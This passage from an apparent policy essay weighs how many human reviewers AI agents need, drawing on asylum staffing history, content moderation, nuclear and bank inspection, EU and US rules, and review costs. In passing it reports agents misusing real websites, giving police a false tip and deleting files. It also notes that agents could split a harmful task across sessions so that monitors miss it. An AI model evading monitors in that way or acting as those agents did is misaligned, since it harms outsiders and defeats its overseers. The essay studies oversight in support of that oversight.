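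The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarizes New York Times reporting that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement. The Act also has a gap that extra investigators could not have closed. According to the same reporting, OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face fell into a gray area because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

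National authorities are responsible for most other AI systems, including many classed as high-risk. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes their job as checking systems after they reach the market, by requesting documents, evaluating systems and imposing fines. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point.

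Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 150 staff in late 2024, by Voss's count. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the institute's initial funding of £100 million with the AI Office's €46.5 million, and mentions at least two people who left Brussels for the institute. In October 2026 the UK government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute tests models and does research but cannot fine anyone. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, does not seem to publish a regular headcount.

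### Content moderators

For more than a decade, social media companies have employed people to review what their software flags. These content moderators are the closest thing to a large existing workforce of reviewers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language and how they train and support them. It does not require them to publish pay or turnover, so public figures for those come mostly from journalists and lawsuits.

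In its first report under the Act, in 2023, TikTok counted 6,125 people moderating content for the EU, where it had about 130 million monthly users. That is about one moderator for every 21,000 users, and about 86 times as many people as the AI Office has in its two main units. Platforms can cut moderation staff quickly. In May 2024 the European Commission said that X had cut its moderation team by almost 20% since the company's previous report and reduced the number of EU languages it covered from 11 to seven.

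Paul Barrett's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), a report from New York University, put the number of Facebook moderators at about 15,000, most of them employed by outside contractors. Users and software flagged about three million items a day, or 200 for each moderator on the payroll. If the relief factor was 1.5, each moderator at work had 300 items to review, which would allow one minute per item in five productive hours. Barrett cited Mark Zuckerberg's estimate that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, and recommended that Facebook double the number of moderators and employ them directly.

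The pay was low for work that required so much judgment. Casey Newton reported in *The Trauma Floor* (2019) that moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix earned $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee earned $240,000. The moderators had nine minutes of "wellness time" a day to recover from what they had seen. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators over psychological harm. The settlement covered 11,250 people, or about $4,600 each before legal fees.

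The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a physician in Kenya had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. The diagnoses show that the work can do serious harm, but not how common the disorder is among moderators, because everyone diagnosed was suing the company.

AI reviewers who read code and lists of commands are unlikely to suffer in the same way, although those who read chatbot conversations may see equally disturbing material. The pressure to outsource the work at low pay seems more likely to affect them too, and it has already affected one kind of AI safety work. *Time* reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had paid a contractor $12.50 an hour for Kenyan workers to label violent and sexual text, which helped build a filter for ChatGPT. The workers took home less than $2 an hour.

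Platforms are now replacing some moderators with AI. In August 2025 TikTok told its British staff that hundreds of moderation jobs were at risk, as it moved work to other offices and contractors and relied more on automation. It said automated systems already removed more than 85% of the posts taken down for breaking its rules. Automation spares people from watching some horrible videos. But the 85% is a share of removals, so it does not include harmful posts that the software missed, and TikTok needs people to look for those.

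### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that develops a high-risk system and the organization that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. Article 14 covers how the developer designs the system and requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It also requires that the people overseeing the system be able to remain aware of "automation bias".

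Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

Neither article sets a ratio, a maximum workload or a minimum time per review. The only staffing number they give is for certain biometric matches, which two people must confirm. Article 26 states that these duties do not affect the deployer's freedom to organize its own resources. An inspector could probably object if a bank assigned one untrained clerk to check 10,000 loan decisions a day, because that person would lack the necessary competence and support. In a less extreme case, the bank could argue that its staffing was adequate, and the inspector would have no required staffing level to cite in reply.

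The deadlines for the duties in both articles have also moved, to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The proposal for this change, in a document on the Council of the EU's website, also replaced companies' general duty to make their staff literate in AI with a duty on governments to encourage AI literacy, but kept the training requirement for deployers of high-risk systems.

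Separate duties already apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to give the people responsible for managing serious risks enough staff, money and computing power, though each company judges how much is enough.

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies have to set up the teams before they know exactly what standards the teams must meet. A company could meet the December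 deadline with a team of five or five hundred, though the standards could later set a minimum.

Congress had three major AI proposals before it in early December, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes how they differ, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

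| Proposal | Main difference | Likely effect on staffing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Staff for the new regulator |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Enough government staff to judge each model without long delays |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions | Permanent posts inside companies, and a financial reason to hire reviewers |

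The last column is an inference from what each proposal would require. As Transformer describes them, none would set the number of reviewers a company must employ. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with staffing, because its evaluators would work for the government and a company could not dismiss them. That would answer the strongest objection to METR's position at Anthropic. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and a new regulator can hire only as many people as Congress funds each year. Hospitals also needed money and available workers before they could meet legal staffing ratios.

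### What a review costs

If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and takes 20 minutes per session, each review costs $10. Reviewing 0.6% of sessions, as in the invented example, would then add an average of 6 cents per session. If a session costs $1 to run, that is a 6% increase, which most companies could probably afford.

But AI is getting cheaper much faster than human labor. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. If the price of the session fell at that rate, it would be 7.7 cents a year later, and the review, still costing 6 cents, would add 78% to it.

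The customer's total cost would have fallen from $1.06 to less than 14 cents, but human review would have grown from 6% of it to 44%, and a manager looking for savings would notice that. Economists call a similar pattern "cost disease", after William Baumol's work in the 1960s on why services that depend on human time become relatively expensive as other things get cheaper. Officials who compared asylums by their weekly cost per patient had far less to gain from cutting attendants, because attendants' wages were about a tenth of Willard's costs.

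The $10 cost per review is also too low if the company pays reviewers for eight hours and gets five hours of review. Each review then costs $16. With 40 reviewers on duty every day, the company would spend about $3.5 million a year on them, before paying for leave. Its 100,000 daily AI sessions would cost $36.5 million a year at the original price. After the price fall, they would cost $2.8 million, which is less than the company would spend on reviewers.

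The result depends heavily on how many sessions people review:

| Assumption | Added to a $1 session | Added to a 7.7-cent session |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% of sessions, $10 a review | 6% | 78% |
| 0.6% of sessions, $16 a review | 9.6% | 125% |
| 0.2% of sessions, $10 a review (two monitors) | 2% | 26% |
| 0.005% of sessions, $10 a review (OpenAI's highest likely rate) | 0.05% | 0.65% |

There are two good replies to the worry that these costs will become unsustainable. First, users rarely keep buying the same level of performance. They often move to a better, more expensive model, so a company that paid $1 a session last year may still pay $1 this year and get more for it. Review would then stay at 6%. But a session that accomplishes more usually leaves more to check, and if the review took an hour instead of 20 minutes, it would add 18%.

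The second reply is that reviewers' tools improve too. Anthropic cut the added cost of one automated check from 23% to about 1%, and a similar improvement in monitors' accuracy would give people fewer false alarms to read. To keep review at 6% of the cheaper session's cost, the company would have to cut the share that people review from 0.6% to about 0.05%. OpenAI's reported rate is already a tenth of that. If its monitor misses very little, human review of its agents will remain cheap for years.

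Random sampling can become cheaper per session as a company grows. Sampling one session in 1,000 adds a cent to the cost of each session, or 13% of the price of a 7.7-cent session. But a sample's precision depends mainly on how many sessions it contains, not on their share of the total. A company that grew tenfold could therefore keep sampling 100 sessions a day and learn as much about its monitor's average performance as before, at a tenth of the cost per session. It would need a larger sample only to check new kinds of work separately.

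The total cost could still rise steeply. If a 13-fold fall in price led a company to run 13 times as many sessions, its spending on AI would stay the same, but it would have to pay 780 reviewers instead of 60. It would probably raise the threshold for flagging a session long before it hired the other 720. This would be sensible if a better monitor justified the higher threshold, but no one could tell from the budget whether it did.

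Overseeing AI costs money for data storage as well as staff. Srikumar and Nguyen note that storing every model call, reasoning step and action quickly becomes impractical for a bank with thousands of new clients a day. They suggest recording only the important details, much as network engineers began logging perhaps one data packet in every thousand.

### Who would pay

The AI Act leaves deployers to pay for most everyday review. One advantage is that a bank considering agents for loans must count the cost of checking them. But a small company may have nobody who can judge an agent's work, and it cannot improve the developer's model. Developers can spread the cost of a better monitor over all their customers, so it makes sense for them to pay for the monitor and for deployers to pay the people who know the business.

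Deciding who should pay outside evaluators is harder, because someone who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. Anthropic says its evaluators should not depend on it financially or hold its shares. Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and office space, so Transluce must get the money for salaries elsewhere. This arrangement protects its independence during a six-week pilot but would be difficult to sustain with hundreds of evaluators at a dozen companies.

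Insurers could pay for some checking or require it, as they do with fire safety. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. Established insurers have been more wary. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude some AI risks from their policies. An insurer can set a sensible premium only if it knows roughly how often agents cause harm, and few companies publish that information. Liability like that in the SAFE AI Act would give developers a stronger reason to buy insurance.

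The remaining possibility is public money. Britain is using taxes, and Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to help embedded evaluators, including with funding, by mid-December 2026, according to EconoTimes. Governments can also charge the companies they supervise. The agency that examines America's national banks gets nearly all its budget from fees on those banks, which cannot choose their examiners.

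The EU already charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for their supervision under the Digital Services Act. A similar fee for AI developers would need a different basis, because a company that spent all its revenue on computing power would have no net income and pay nothing.

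## How far does the asylum record apply to AI?

The asylum record gives good reason to worry that human oversight of AI will decline without anyone deciding that it should. But it doesn't support applying a one-to-ten staffing ratio to AI reviewers, because hospitals needed more attendants to look after more patients properly, whereas a company can run more AI sessions with the same number of reviewers if its automated monitor is good enough.

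### The argument in four premises

Neither historians of the asylum nor researchers on AI oversight seem to have made the argument that connects the two. It has four premises:

1. Supervision gets worse as the time for each case falls.
2. The number of cases grows faster than the budget for supervising them.
3. The people who set the budget do not readily see or bear the harm.
4. Once the standard has fallen, nothing restores it unless somebody outside can enforce it.

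If all four are true of AI, human oversight will get worse and stay worse until a regulator, a court or somebody else with power over the companies steps in.

### Time for each case

The hospital evidence that staff time matters is fairly good. Care was rushed at Toronto, where attendants were scarce, and deaths fell in Queensland's hospitals after the state required more nurses. But extra staff were not enough to stop abuse at Bryce and Searcy, where it was still widespread when the judge accepted the staffing in 1997.

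For AI, the evidence that reviewers miss more when they have less time per case is indirect. Laboratory volunteers miss more signals the longer they keep watch, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests than at the start. Both results concern how long people had been working, not how many minutes they had for each case. A direct test would be to give reviewers the same sessions for two, ten or twenty minutes and count what they missed. Time per case probably does matter, since nobody can check 34 hours of an agent's work in two minutes. But it is clearly not all that matters, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

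### Caseload and budget

In many hospitals, patient numbers grew faster than budgets, but New York's budgets probably kept up and Alabama's hospitals eventually emptied. Growth made staffing ratios harder to maintain, and a legislature could choose to relieve that pressure with more money.

AI use can grow much faster than any asylum did. A company whose volume doubled every six months would grow as much in eight months as a hospital that went from 250 patients to 600. But sessions are the wrong thing to count. Every patient needed some of an attendant's time every day, so on a ward:

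time per patient = attendants' hours ÷ patients

Reviewers open only the sessions that the monitor flags or that the company picks at random, so for AI:

time per review = reviewers' hours ÷ (sessions × share reviewed)

The invented company with 40 reviewers on duty could therefore grow from 100,000 sessions a day to a million and still allow 20 minutes per review, if people reviewed 0.06% of sessions instead of 0.6%. Oversight would be worse if the company had reached that lower rate just by making its monitor less sensitive, rather than more accurate.

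The reviewers' day would look much the same in both cases, so a decline would be harder to notice than in an asylum, where a visitor could count the patients and attendants on a ward. A visitor to the review team would see forty people working carefully, but would not see the sessions that nobody had opened, which is where any neglect would be.

### Who sees the harm

The asylum record's strongest evidence for AI oversight concerns how poorly officials checked the care patients received. Officials compared weekly costs and seldom saw a ward at night. Isaac Ray thought most patients' complaints were false. In 1895, New York's legislators accepted that cuts had done no damage because the people who had made the cuts said so.

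Whether the premise holds for AI depends on who is harmed. If a coding agent deletes its own company's files, the company that decided how much to spend on oversight also bears the loss. If an agent breaks into another company's systems or wrongly turns down a loan, somebody else does. The loan applicant is in a particularly weak position because she may never find out about the error. Even the Philadelphia police did not know about the false murder tip until Anthropic told them. A law that made developers liable for harm to outsiders would make the premise false for more uses of AI.

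### Recovery without an enforcer

Even in hospitals, conditions sometimes recovered after they had declined. By 1885 a dozen American asylums had practically given up mechanical restraint, apparently without a court order, though this took a change of policy more than a larger budget. In New York, Alabama, California and Queensland, where staffing clearly improved, a government or a court brought about the change. Alabama took decades because the court could not supply the money.

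These cases may also exaggerate the importance of enforcement. Lawsuits and commissions produce many records, while a superintendent who persuaded his trustees to pay for six more attendants might have left only a line in the accounts.

AI oversight is too new to test this premise, and it has no agreed staffing standard that could fall and recover. Companies have tightened controls without being ordered to. Anthropic, for example, switched off live internet access in its internal tests after it found its models misusing real websites. But it already knew about that problem, and a company is less likely to hire people to look for problems it doesn't know about.

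### How AI sessions differ from patients

The hospital owed its patients care, and an attendant who read to a patient or took him walking was helping to treat him as well as guarding him. This time was worth paying for, and a patient left alone all day lost something, even if nothing went wrong. When a harmless AI session goes unread, the only loss is a little information about how well the monitor works. This is the best reason to expect that AI can be overseen with far fewer people per case.

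AI sessions also leave records. Nobody at Sunnyside could go back and check what had happened between patrols at night, but Anthropic could search 481 million records months after the event. A company can pause an agent, repeat its task, or show one session to ten reviewers and compare their answers. It can also refuse work more easily than John Gray could refuse patients at Utica, because patients he refused could be left in a poorhouse, while starting fewer sessions usually just loses money or delays work. However, reviewing the record of a harmful action, such as deleting a database, does not undo it.

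Software can do the first round of checking, which no machine could do on a ward. Companies can also test their minimum staffing without hurting anyone, by planting fake harmful sessions for reviewers to find. The superintendents never tested their minimum, and finding the point at which care broke down would have meant neglecting patients on purpose.

Other differences make AI harder to oversee. An agent can send a payment before a reviewer has finished reading the previous step. Agents that exchange messages can divide a harmful task among themselves, so each session looks harmless to a reviewer who sees only one.

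Copies of the same model can also fail together after a faulty update. In the invented example, ten sessions a day are harmful, or 3,650 a year. If all 3,650 happened on one day and the monitor flagged every one, the 40 reviewers would need about six days to read them. A team large enough for the average day would be far too small for a failure of that size.

### Did Gheel or the cottages need fewer staff?

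Gheel, a farming district in Belgium, cared for patients in ordinary homes. For centuries people had brought relatives with mental illness to a shrine there, and local families took them in as lodgers. Gheel became a state asylum in the 1850s. *Two Days at Gheel* describes a July 1889 visit by Tuttle, then a physician at the McLean Asylum in Massachusetts. About 1,700 patients lived among 10,000 other residents, and 993 families housed patients, usually two each.

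He described a medical and nursing staff of twenty, or one for every 85 patients: a chief physician, four assistants, six supervisors who each covered a sixth of the district, and nine nuns and attendants in a small infirmary. The American superintendents' minimum would have required 170 attendants. But if one adult in each family counts as an attendant, Gheel had one for every 1.7 patients. It needed fewer employees than an American asylum because families did most of the work in their homes, and it paid them 12 to 19 cents a day for each poor patient.

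This left very little supervision of the families. Each supervisor had about 280 patients. Tuttle's guide, who was one of them, visited acute cases every week and chronic cases every two weeks, which at that caseload means at least 24 visits a day, six days a week. Tuttle called the supervision "most certainly inadequate" and thought that patients' safety rested largely on the character of the families. One hostess told him that Gheel had not allowed restraint for many years, yet in other houses he saw four women sitting in chairs with a bar across the front. (Some of the bars might only have kept a frail person from falling.)

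Gheel also chose its patients. The infirmary observed newcomers, and those who were suicidal, violent or likely to keep running away went to a closed asylum. So Gheel's record isn't evidence that other patients would have been safe with so little supervision. Tuttle still thought that family care, with proper selection and supervision, was a very good arrangement for a small class of patients. The colony kept growing and had 3,000 patients by 1930, according to *The Colony of Gheel*.

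American reformers proposed a smaller change, putting patients in detached houses on the hospital's grounds. The Illinois State Commissioners of Public Charities quoted Rutherford, a Scottish asylum physician, who said he did not care what the house was if he had a skilled physician and "competent, trained attendants." Illinois built its hospital at Kankakee mostly on this plan for less than $670 a patient, about half the usual cost.

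Kirkbride had built one cottage in 1854 and decided against a second. He said even the highest officer would find excuses not to visit it on a cold or stormy night. The commissioners thought an attendant on a distant ward was just as far out of the superintendent's sight as one in a cottage, and that the telephone had made supervision easier. They gave no figures for attendants, so their evidence shows a saving on buildings but none on staff. Rutherford's remark also suggests no saving on staff, because if the house hardly matters, nearly everything depends on the attendants.

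AI companies can copy both things that Gheel did. They can give agents only tasks in which a mistake would do little harm, which reduces the oversight the agents need. They can also leave the checking to their customers, so that the company's own review team stays small while thousands of people elsewhere check the agents' work, some of them badly. A company that reported very few reviewers could be doing either.

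### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Attendants dealt with every patient themselves. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors mostly check whether others are doing their jobs properly, so they are a better comparison for the outside evaluators now working inside AI companies.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own inspectors at nuclear plants. According to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, the program began with a trial in 1974, and the inspectors' assessments appear in quarterly public reports. In 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, the commission decided to place at least one inspector at every plant site. NRC's *Benchmarking* counts 119 inspectors at 57 locations, or about two at each.

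A different agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks. It had 3,138 employees in 2025, 66% of them examiners, according to its annual report in the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's Financial Statements* (2026). In September 2024 it supervised 1,040 banks and other institutions with about $16 trillion in assets, according to the Treasury Department. That is an average of about two examiners per institution, though the largest banks have whole teams and small ones get periodic visits.

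These numbers depend much more on the number of companies than on how much business they do. A bank examiner checks whether the bank's own controls would catch a bad loan, rather than rereading every loan. Outside evaluators of AI could likewise remain a fairly small group as the number of sessions grew, as long as the companies' own staff did the daily checking. An asylum could not reduce its need for ward staff in this way.

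The NRC, like the banks' supervisor, charges the industry it oversees. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) states that the agency must recover about $819 million of its $972 million budget in fees. The agency's standard rate is $337 an hour, including overhead, and it assumes that an employee does 1,481 hours of direct work a year. At that rate, two inspectors at a plant cost about $1 million a year. The plant must pay the fees and cannot dismiss the inspectors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access.

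An inspector who spends years at one plant may start to see things as its managers do. To prevent this, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long inspectors stay. Its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* also requires inspectors to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and their managers must assess their objectivity every year. In banking, federal law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they recently examined until a year after they leave their agency.

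The NRC has loosened its limit over time. The limit was five years in 1997, when the agency thought it had helped keep inspectors objective (NRC, 1997). It later became seven, and in September 2025 the commissioners approved ten because they had trouble filling the posts (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2025). *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) explains that inspectors have to live near their plants and that the old limit forced them to keep moving. The superintendents similarly raised their limit on hospital size in 1866, when states did not build enough hospitals. AI evaluators could face the same choice, since few people are qualified and the companies want to hire many of them.

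In March 2026 the NRC adopted changes to its inspections of nuclear plants. Together with others made or proposed since 2025, these changes cut routine inspection hours by 38%, though the NRC kept at least two inspectors at each plant. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives two reasons: plants perform better than they did in 2000, and several kinds of inspection took a lot of work but found very little. The agency may well be right, but few findings can mean either that a plant is safe or that inspectors are missing things. A low flag rate at an AI company is ambiguous in the same way. Counting only the inspectors at each plant would miss the cut, just as Sunnyside's payroll did not show how few attendants were on its wards.

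The NRC is also handing over some of its tests to nuclear plants, which will run their own mock attacks by 2028 while the agency observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). A plant that designs the attack on itself has a reason to make it easy to repel, and an AI company that inserts its own test cases has a similar reason to make them easy.

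Bank supervision is shrinking too. The agency that insures bank deposits lost 20% of its staff in 2025, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. Price (2026) reported for Reuters that the Federal Reserve had told banks to report examiners who did not follow its new standards, and had restricted reviews that look at the same issue in several large banks at once. Reviews across several companies would be especially useful for AI, because companies that use the same model may share its faults. Fees and legal powers protect inspectors from the companies they inspect, but a government that wants less inspection can still cut their staff or restrict their reviews.

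### What carries over

The way hospital staffing standards fell applies to AI oversight better than the standards themselves do. A hospital's ratio could slip without anyone voting to lower it. A company can lower its standard even more easily, because an engineer can cut the number of reviews in an afternoon by raising the monitor's threshold for flagging a session.

The asylum record applies best to work in which a person has to review every case, such as approving irreversible commands, because more cases then require more hours, as they did on the wards. It applies least to a company's internal coding agent if the company has tested its monitor well and would bear most of the damage itself. Most uses of AI probably fall between these, and the asylum record is not enough to determine how many reviewers they need. That number depends mainly on how much harm the monitor misses, which someone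 who does not control the review budget should measure.
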